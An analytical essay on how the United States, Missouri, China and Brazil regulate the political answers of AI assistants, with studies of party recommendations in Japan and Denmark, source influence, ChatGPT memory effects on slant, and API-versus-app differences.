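*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful on factual questions, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to tilt their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements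 or can readily see them.

Some of the complaints behind the order concern real faults, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. But its definition of DEI also includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and the only dogma the order names comes from the left. If someone in a federal agency asks a model why Black families own less wealth than white ones, an answer about decades of discrimination in mortgage lending could count as historical accuracy under the first principle and as dogma under the second. An answer that left out lending would avoid that risk, although the omission would frame the issue just as much.

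In December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the second principle without the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; user guides; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask about system prompts, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

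Vought's example of such a test is paired prompts on political topics, which is Anthropic's method. A company can therefore define neutrality, grade itself by that definition and offer the score as evidence that it meets the federal standard. The government gets a check that takes little work, but it leaves much of the definition of neutrality to the developers it wanted to restrain.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It also tells agencies to make the relevant terms "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, that vendor must then pay for removing its model.

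Soon after the deadline, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most large developers already had contracts. Her organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its replies about "white genocide" and the Holocaust, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use. If those replies did not prompt a review, it's hard to see what the neutrality principle would rule out apart from the left-wing content it was written to target.

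### How the contract terms softened in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. The wording changed a great deal between drafts.

| Version | What the contractor had to do | How it treated ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model followed the principles | Named DEI as a prohibited dogma |
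| June draft | Ensure that it followed them | Prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" in general, including through training data, system prompts or retrieval |
| Final clause, effective 19 October | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Dropped the ban on partisan judgements, but let the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

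The June draft was the strictest. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the government could run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, and would have to reveal them only if it acted against a contractor for bias. Vendors would have had to meet a definition of neutrality they could not read. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

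The final clause is milder but leaves the government plenty of discretion. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can still run automated assessments for bias and for "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time. A contractor that loses a contract for cause pays at most 25% of the affected order in removal costs. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs more biased. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, so the wording may change again. The executive order behind the clause remains in force, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request.

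Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah". *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. If an assistant mentions climate change when someone asks about flood insurance, one tester might consider it useful context and another might consider it unsolicited ideology.

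### Missouri's letters

State officials have less buying power than the federal government, but they can investigate. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which several chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism and put Trump last. Bailey treated the ranking as a factual error, citing Trump's support for Israel. He suggested the answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records on how the companies selected or suppressed material. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

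That question has no neutral answer, since any ranking puts somebody last. OpenAI's test would probably penalise a ranking as a personal opinion, and might penalise a refusal as well. An attorney general who starts from the conclusion that Trump belongs higher is applying a much simpler standard. Letters like these can influence a company without going to court, because responding to them costs far more than softening an answer about one politician. Advertising an assistant as objective may also make it easier to bring a deception claim against the company.

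### Are an assistant's answers protected speech?

The First Amendment limits what governments can demand of private speakers, but the Supreme Court has said more about feeds than about assistants. Moody v. NetChoice (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a feed such as Facebook's is expression when the platform compiles it according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper selects opinion pieces. She wrote that a state could not interfere with that expression "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

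The Court did not finally strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Kagan left open how the ruling applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, as much engagement ranking does. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded the discussion of expression as nonbinding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

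Barrett's doubt applies more strongly to assistants, because no one at OpenAI or Anthropic chooses the sentences in a particular answer or usually knows what they will be. The law professor Peter Salib has argued on similar grounds that AI outputs are not protected speech, but Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that they generally are, partly because users have a right to receive information. Developers also write detailed rules for how their models should treat politics that closely resemble a newspaper's editorial guidelines.

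Courts have barely begun to settle this. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. A state law that ordered every assistant to be "balanced" would probably face a serious challenge because it would target the political content of answers, though the challenge could still fail under Moody.

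### The government as customer

The federal order avoids part of this question because it governs purchases. Its supporters can argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for slanted tools, and that an agency choosing software to summarise evidence or answer the public has good reason to care about accuracy. Trump wrote in the order that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Vendors may also comply by disclosing ideological judgements instead of removing them, and disclosure would help any buyer.

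The problem with this defence is that the buyer also decides what counts as slant. At the signing, Trump encouraged American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). His appeal went well beyond what agencies buy. Even under the milder clause, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

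Supporters could reply that every customer sets specifications, and that a company that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere. The Supreme Court has given this argument some weight, but in 2013 it struck down a rule that required groups to formally oppose prostitution to receive federal money to fight AIDS. The government could decide what its money paid for, but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. By that reasoning, it seems defensible for the government to require a neutral system prompt for an agency's copy of a model, but not to pressure the company to change the version the public uses.

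The order covers how a model is "developed", and a developer that changes its post-training to satisfy an agency may well give everyone else the same model. Only Grok had shifted noticeably in Brookings' quizzes, so the order had probably not changed public products much by late 2025. But Brookings ran those quizzes before agencies had to put the principles into their contracts.

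## State rules for political answers in China and Brazil

The American order binds companies only when they sell to federal agencies, but China and Brazil regulate the political answers that ordinary users get. On paper, China prescribes viewpoints by keeping those answers within limits set by the Communist Party, while Brazil bans a type of advice by forbidding assistants to rank or recommend candidates. The difference is less clear in practice, partly because Brazil's ban is worded more broadly than anyone has managed to apply it.

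### China's tests before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues. They also ban content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as pornography and discriminatory content. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can therefore hold back a model before the public uses it.

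A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 required developers to keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The questions it should answer had to cover China's political system, history and national heroes. A model that refused all political questions would fail, so developers had to train it to discuss some political subjects acceptably, and the rules therefore produce official phrasing as much as refusals.

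The Measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An American firm that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for American customers does not have to follow the Measures, but the model may still behave as its Chinese developer trained it to.

### What travels with the weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs an app and publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. In early 2025, users of the app saw it begin answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and then delete them. A filter on DeepSeek's servers can do that, but it would not affect anyone who runs the weights elsewhere.

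*R1dacted* (2025) studied "local" censorship, the part that stays in the model. The study collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model used in R1's training. V3 gave one type of censored response to 1,296 prompts (12.92%) and a second type, mostly refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, to 48 (0.48%).

The researchers chose these prompts because they had triggered censorship in R1, so the figures aren't general censorship rates and somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two models. Even so, R1 censored a large set of questions that V3 mostly didn't, although the same company made both models under the same law. The difference probably comes from how DeepSeek trained each model, so a result for one Chinese model doesn't reliably predict how another will behave.

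People who download the weights can also retrain them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Downloaded copies therefore keep the censorship by default, but a host with enough skill and motivation can remove much of it. Most hosts have little reason to do so if their customers want help with code.

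*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models refused questions about political figures. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. The pattern by prompt language was less clear. Both models refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

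If Chinese censorship fully explained the refusals, Chinese models would probably refuse most often when prompted in Chinese. The researchers also note that some apparent refusals are only statements that the model has no information about the person, which could be more common in languages where it has less training text. Differences in refusals between political figures are therefore better evidence of political control than differences between languages.

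### Do models share their makers' ideology?

Counting refusals misses answers that are fluent but slanted. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues, looked instead at how models describe people. The study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, and Dolan (2026) gives details of the published version in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

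The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people born after 1850, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated, on a five-point scale, how positively its own descriptions portrayed these people. The researchers used tags from a scheme for analysing party platforms to link the people to values such as human rights or market regulation, and to see which values went with more positive descriptions.

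Western models were generally more positive about people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models were more positive about people associated with state stability and economic control, and more critical of people China regards as dissidents. The same model also assessed people differently in different languages. Someone who looks up a Chinese dissident may therefore get a less favorable description, even if the model answers the question and says nothing false.

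The study is good evidence that models from different places differ, but weaker evidence that their makers' beliefs cause the difference. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text, much of it already censored, and they have to satisfy the regulator whatever they believe. De Bie compares the results with the views people "commonly" perceive the makers to hold, and the researchers did not survey developers' opinions. Each model also graded its own prose, which is another weakness because a model biased against a dissident may rate its own harsh description as neutral.

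Models from the same country also differ. Among Chinese models, Qwen seemed more internationally oriented, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan stayed closer to domestic perspectives, so the law evidently leaves developers some choice. Among American models, Gemini favoured progressive values and Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism, though no state rule required either. Readers had placed Grok on the left in 2025, so the direction of its slant again depends on the test.

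De Bie concedes that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but argues that they could still matter given how widely people use these models.

### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which both writes election rules and judges election disputes, unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* on 2 March 2026. The resolution bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if the user asks. Nor may they offer opinions, recommend a vote or favour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly". Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rule, wanted to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

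In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcomed the ban because assistants' personalised answers escape public scrutiny, so errors and unequal treatment are hard to spot. They cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information.

The rule had little immediate effect. Within weeks, AFP reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates, and all three gave rankings, according to Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box*. ChatGPT named two right-wing governors as the "technically" best options.

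For *Boca de IA* (2026), researchers at ITS Rio, a Rio de Janeiro institute, put questions such as "Who should I vote for?" to seven assistants in March, before the rule applied, and again in May, after it did. They opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for each question.

| Assistant | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
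| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **78%** |
| **Average without Meta AI** | **77%** | **74%** |

Meta AI accounts for all of the overall rise, so the rise doesn't show that the rule backfired. Meta AI blocked election questions in March. Meta moved to a new family of models in April, and by May the assistant ranked candidates in every answer. The average for the other six assistants fell slightly, but this means little because most of the percentages are consistent with eleven answers per assistant, so a single answer changes a score by nine points.

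The definition of ranking matters more. No settled case law exists, so ITS Rio counted ranking by any criterion as a violation. When its researchers asked Claude for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to recommend one but listed the leading contenders with their poll standings. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came first and Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, second. Newspapers publish similar lists throughout a campaign, and it is debatable whether the court meant to ban such lists.

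By the fourth round, in August, assistants ranked candidates in 90% of cases, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). That round covered governors' races in every state instead of five, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Ekō's three voters

Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, tested how AI assistants answer users with different politics, which new accounts can't show. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers created three fictional voters (one right-wing, one progressive and one neutral) and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions as each voter. They checked the answers against electoral law, court decisions, official information and news reports.

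In *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos*, Lopes (2026) reports that 24% of Meta AI's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12% for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini. Gemini and ChatGPT differed by only one answer in 25. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) describes a serious error in which Meta AI denied that Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or jailed over the attempted coup.

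On candidates, the assistants mostly followed the profile. Grok suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative, adding that voting for Lula "makes no sense based on the profile you described", and suggested Lula to the progressive. Both suggestions seem to break the rule, but neither shows that Grok's owner favours a candidate. It is reasonable for a user to describe her views and ask which candidate fits them, but Brazil's ban treats the reply like an endorsement planted by the company. A broad ban does avoid the need to determine whether a recommendation came from the user's views or the owner's, which an outsider can't tell from a single recommendation.

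### Enforcement before the vote

In July, four civil society groups asked federal electoral prosecutors to sue over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The prosecutors opened an inquiry and asked six companies to respond to the published tests, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*. The court was short of staff, and the only direct penalty it could impose for breaking the rule was to bar Meta and Kwai, a video platform, from selling election advertising.

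The court could demand written plans explaining how each company would comply, and an order from the TSE (2026) on 30 July set the terms for them. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), dated 16 August, covers ChatGPT but puts the API and business uses outside its main scope. It also disclaims responsibility for content from other companies' apps that run inside ChatGPT. If the court accepts these limits, the plan would offer little assurance about a chatbot that a newspaper or a campaign builds on OpenAI's models.

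Google, Meta and X also filed plans, but the list in *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (Souza, 2026) does not include Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity. On 14 September, less than three weeks before the first round, the court was still reviewing the plans.

On 2 September, the court's own anti-disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them for candidates, according to *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (The Brazilian Report, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with ITS Rio's 90%, unless the unit counted only open endorsements. Later that month, *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported on a much larger test, covering 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations, in which assistants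 also suggested candidates.

No penalty against a chatbot company seems to have followed before the vote, but the court moved faster on feeds. On 23 October, two days before the scheduled run-off, one of its judges gave X and Meta 24 hours to explain their alleged favouring of accounts that supported Flávio Bolsonaro. The order followed a complaint by Lula and demanded data on AI and on how the platforms distribute posts (Mendes, 2026, *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*). Rivals can complain about feeds more easily than about assistants because they can see the posts.

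### Framing without a recommendation

An assistant that never recommends a candidate still has to name them in some order. The Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, found that Lula came before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led many polls, which probably explains most of the pattern. Alphabetical order doesn't explain it, since Bolsonaro would come first by either first name or surname.

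Listing candidates in poll order presents the election as a contest between two people, even though the order looks objective. ITS Rio found that few assistants mentioned the smallest parties' candidates. A company that wants to obey the ban will probably replace advice with lists and poll figures, so someone who asks about health policy may hear only what the front-runners propose.

Read literally, Brazil's ban on indirect favouring also covers framing, since an answer that opens with crime helps whoever is campaigning on crime, even if it names nobody. But enforcing that reading would require a standard for how much space crime, health and the economy each deserve, and Brazil's court has not set one. Testers have counted rankings because they are easy to recognise, so in practice the ban does not restrict most framing.

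China's rules apply directly to framing. If someone asks about the camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims, and the answer uses the government's term, "vocational training centres", that wording defines the problem, in Entman's terms, as extremism and unemployment and the remedy as schooling. Official phrasing is probably a more effective form of control than refusal, which at least alerts the reader that something is missing. It is also harder for auditors to count.

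De Bie thinks neutrality "cannot even be defined" and would rather have governments prevent monopolies and protect a variety of assistants, much as democracies protect a free press. Unlike the Chinese approach, his proposal doesn't give officials control of political framing, which is a large advantage, but it depends on people using more than one assistant.

Britain's Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, has asked for legal duties on chatbots. A duty to give correct voting dates and registration rules would be much easier to test than Brazil's ban, because there are right answers to check against, but it would not cover how chatbots frame candidates and issues.

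## Election answers in Japan and the United States: the effect of sources and of user memory

Brazil's rule binds companies, but some strong influences on an election answer come from publishers and users. Publishers write the pages an assistant learns from or retrieves, and users supply the conversations its memory draws on. In 2026 researchers studied sources during Japan's general election and memory during the American midterms. A single opinion in the user's question could almost completely change which party the assistant recommended, while memory changed the slant of answers only slightly. The effect of sources is probably real but harder to isolate.

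### How one opinion led to one party

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied Japan's Lower House election of 8 February. The prime minister had called it four days before a 13-day campaign began, so voters had little time to compare eleven parties. News media reported that more voters were turning to chatbots. The researchers used the part of the ballot where people vote for a party instead of a local candidate, which removes most tactical reasons for backing a second choice.

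The researchers invented 1,100 voters, one for each combination of 2 sexes, 11 regions, living in a city or not, and 25 opinion profiles. Twenty-four profiles consisted of a single left- or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues, and the control profile had no opinion. The researchers described every voter to each of five models daily for a week, but technical faults cut one model's run to five days, leaving 36,300 observations. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched X as well as the web. Each prompt told the model to check the latest news and write the name of one party on the first line.

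When voters stated right-leaning opinions on defence and the constitution, the AI assistants mostly recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Left-leaning opinions on most issues led them to recommend the Japanese Communist Party (JCP). The table gives the change in JCP recommendations, in percentage points, compared with voters who stated no opinion.

| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok without X search | Grok with X search |
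|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution as it is | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Make it easier for long-term foreign residents to settle | +19 | +77 | +21 | +73 | +63 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 | +46 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |

By comparison, the voter's sex changed the LDP's share by at most 7 points.

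On every issue where the JCP took a left-leaning position, at least one other party shared it, usually the Social Democratic Party (SDP) and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, a newer left-wing party. In a newspaper questionnaire, for example, only the JCP and the SDP said they wanted defence spending below 2% of GDP. When a voter wanted to spend less on defence, a model that split its answers evenly between the two parties would name the JCP half the time, but the five models named it roughly 59% to 87% of the time. On the consumption tax, where six parties wanted a permanent cut or abolition, the JCP gained almost nothing.

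The prompt asked for a single party, as in Convovo's test of American races, so these figures don't measure how strongly a model favours the JCP. Some of the preference may be reasonable, since the JCP is much larger than the SDP and a model might break a tie by choosing the larger party.

The models also showed no general left-wing bias. When the voter stated no opinion, three of the five named the LDP in 41% to 50% of their answers, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused more than half the time.

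### Was it the party's website?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could access. The JCP's website, which includes the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (Red Flag), is fully open, while major Japanese newspapers use technical barriers to keep AI software off their pages. Party sites, mostly the JCP's, were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers.

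The researchers also had the models classify 30 web addresses as news media or public relations. The models recognised established newspapers and broadcasters almost every time, but they often classified Akahata as news, and web search did not reliably help. Akahata is hard to classify because it has a masthead, signed editorials and reports laid out like those of a commercial paper. Someone who asks about the constitution could therefore get one party's case for keeping it, presented as reporting.

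If this account is right, publishers gain or lose influence by allowing or blocking AI software. A newspaper that blocks it to protect its copyright has a legitimate reason, but doing so also gives more influence to political parties, which want assistants to repeat their material and have no reason to block the software.

The account is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, because the researchers never varied which sites a model could read. Some of their results also count against it. National newspapers were the main type of source in 48% of answers from the web-only version of Grok, yet on most issues that version named the JCP more often than GPT-5 Mini did.

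The pattern also largely held without web search. In March, Miyazaki and Hall tested four larger models on a smaller set of voters. Left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the JCP by 56 points with search and 60 without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the increases were 43 and 42 points. Live pages did seem to matter for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the effect of voters' opinions was much weaker without search.

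So most of the models probably learned in training to connect these opinions with the JCP. An open website could have contributed, since developers can collect its text, but so could a century of other people's writing about the party, which was founded in 1922. If training is the main cause, a newspaper that opened its pages tomorrow would have a limited effect on recommendations until developers trained new models.

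A Danish test from February and March 2026 gives another reason to look at training. Researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to a voting quiz and asked several leading models to recommend a party for each. According to the University of Copenhagen press release *Researchers*, the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The last three are all on the right, but so is Liberal Alliance, so a leftward lean explains only part of the pattern.

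The Danish researchers gave the models no background material, so current web pages can't explain the result. Stephanie Brandl, who led the work, points out that most of the models learned mainly from English-language text, much of it American, and that nobody knows how well they understand Danish politics. A party that rarely appears in that text could drop out of the recommendations without anyone at the company or the party deciding that it should.

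### Official, partisan and state sources

The main sources for answers about American elections depend on the question. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June, covering voting in ten states. The models mostly cited government sites on practical matters such as registration, and mostly cited news media when the question contained a disputed claim, such as one about voting machines. Election officials therefore have more influence over what people learn about how to vote, and news publishers over what they learn about whether the vote is fair.

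Meta's model was the only one that tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. No model cited X, not even Grok. In the Japanese test, however, the version of Grok instructed to search X cited it more than any other site, so the sources a model cites depend partly on where it is told to look.

A determined publisher can influence an assistant's answers more where good sources are scarce. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, where De la Fuente and colleagues work, had earlier investigated chatbots surfacing Russian state media. That work showed that hostile actors can influence answers by targeting subjects with little authoritative coverage, known as data voids. A new rumour about one county's ballot boxes might be a data void, unlike the date of an American election.

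Models seem unlikely to accept outright falsehoods about well-known disputes. In the June test, no model affirmed more than 4% of the misleading claims in the English questions. Influencing what models emphasize is probably easier, because there may be nothing false for them to refute.

Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who argue in Politico Magazine that leading chatbots cite partisan websites, so voters get "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". But a citation doesn't show that the answer kept the source's slant, since a model can tone down a source when summarizing it.

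The best evidence on this comes from the summarising tools built into web browsers. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and used a language model to rate the slant of both articles and summaries. Neutral articles got a neutral summary 95% of the time, but only about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a summary less slanted than the original.

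They did not soften all partisan material equally. Of the articles favourable to Republicans, 41% got a more neutral summary, compared with 23% of those hostile to Republicans. Hostile articles were also much more common in the sample, so the balance among items that still took a side shifted:

hostile articles per favourable article, before = 4,203 ÷ 835 ≈ 5.0

hostile summaries per favourable summary, after = (4,203 × 0.774) ÷ (835 × 0.588) ≈ 6.6

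(This excludes the few neutral articles whose summaries gained a slant.) Someone who read only the summaries would see fewer partisan items about Republicans, but a more lopsided set of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how journalists express support and hostility rather than a bias in the tools. That may be true in general, but Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

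When a model summarizes an article in a browser, the reader picks the article, the publisher chooses the subject and most of the facts, and the model sets the tone. The model can also add material. Researchers could not fully verify about 15% of the sentences in an average summary against the article. A chatbot with web search has more control because it also picks the articles. A partisan publisher can still benefit from a toned-down answer if the answer keeps the publisher's choice of subject and facts.

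Readers may not be looking for this. The Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews with twenty people who all preferred using AI to visiting a news publisher directly, partly because they believed AI tools were less biased.

### Memory in 160 real accounts

Two neighbours who ask an AI assistant the same question may get answers from the same sources, but the assistant's memory of each user can still make the answers differ. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested this between 31 October and 3 November 2026 with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers about their politics, and the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's own account to ask about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

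The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a single answer from each setting would probably differ even if memory did nothing. The repeats show how much of the difference is ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap in slant between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

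Suppose one user's answers score 1 and 2 with memory, and −1 and 0 without it. The four gaps between an answer with memory and an answer without it are 2, 1, 3 and 2, which average 2. The two answers within each setting differ by 1, and subtracting that from 2 leaves a memory effect of 1 point. Without the repeated answers, a researcher would have attributed all 2 points to memory.

Across the whole audit, the effect was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). That figure shows only that memory changes the slant of answers. On direction, the researchers found that answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. If slant follows a bell curve, this would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. (It isn't comparable with the 0.12 SD change in the X experiment, which measured people's opinions and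 not the text they read.)

ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project reported that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone overall, so they think the slant came from what the answers emphasised, which is very close to Entman's definition of framing. Users would have trouble noticing the slant because they normally see only one version of the answer.

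The project reports that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but a gap between two answers doesn't show which one is further from neutral. For example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory removed a Democratic slant. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, including a recommendation to vote for the Democrat. If ChatGPT leans left by default, as most American tests suggest, memory may often bring Republicans' answers closer to the centre and move Democrats' answers further from it.

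The changes in the two examples are much larger than average. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how common such large changes are.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers without being told which had used memory. If a judge rates most political text as left-leaning, the error should largely cancel out when the two settings are compared, because it affects both. A bigger worry is that a mention of the user's job or family could reveal that memory was on. It's also unclear whether ordinary readers would notice a difference of 0.1 points.

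The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The evidence for a shift towards the user's party is weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence for an overall memory effect (p < 0.001). The audit could also understate the total effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT still has access to some details about the user when memory is off.

Tests with invented users may exaggerate the effect of memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied ChatGPT's memory with personas that had distinct political views, and Ekō's testers in Brazil posed as voters with clear politics. An invented conservative's history contains little besides conservative politics, whereas a real account is mostly recipes, homework and work emails. That may be one reason the Princeton effect is so much smaller than Grok's switch from one Brazilian candidate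 to another.

### Why a test through the API can misdescribe the app

The Princeton researchers avoided the API. Two other studies from 2026 support that choice by measuring how the API's answers differ from the app's, but neither tested political slant.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems answered identical questions sent through the API and the app within seconds of each other. The API answers were more consistent and, on average, 3.4 percentage points more accurate. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

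The gap did not reliably close when the researchers added publicly circulating versions of the apps' system prompts to their API queries, which don't otherwise include them. Memory and web search are unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers had turned off memory and had either turned off web search or told the model not to use it. Companies don't disclose exactly which model version answers in the app, so outsiders can't tell where the rest of the gap comes from.

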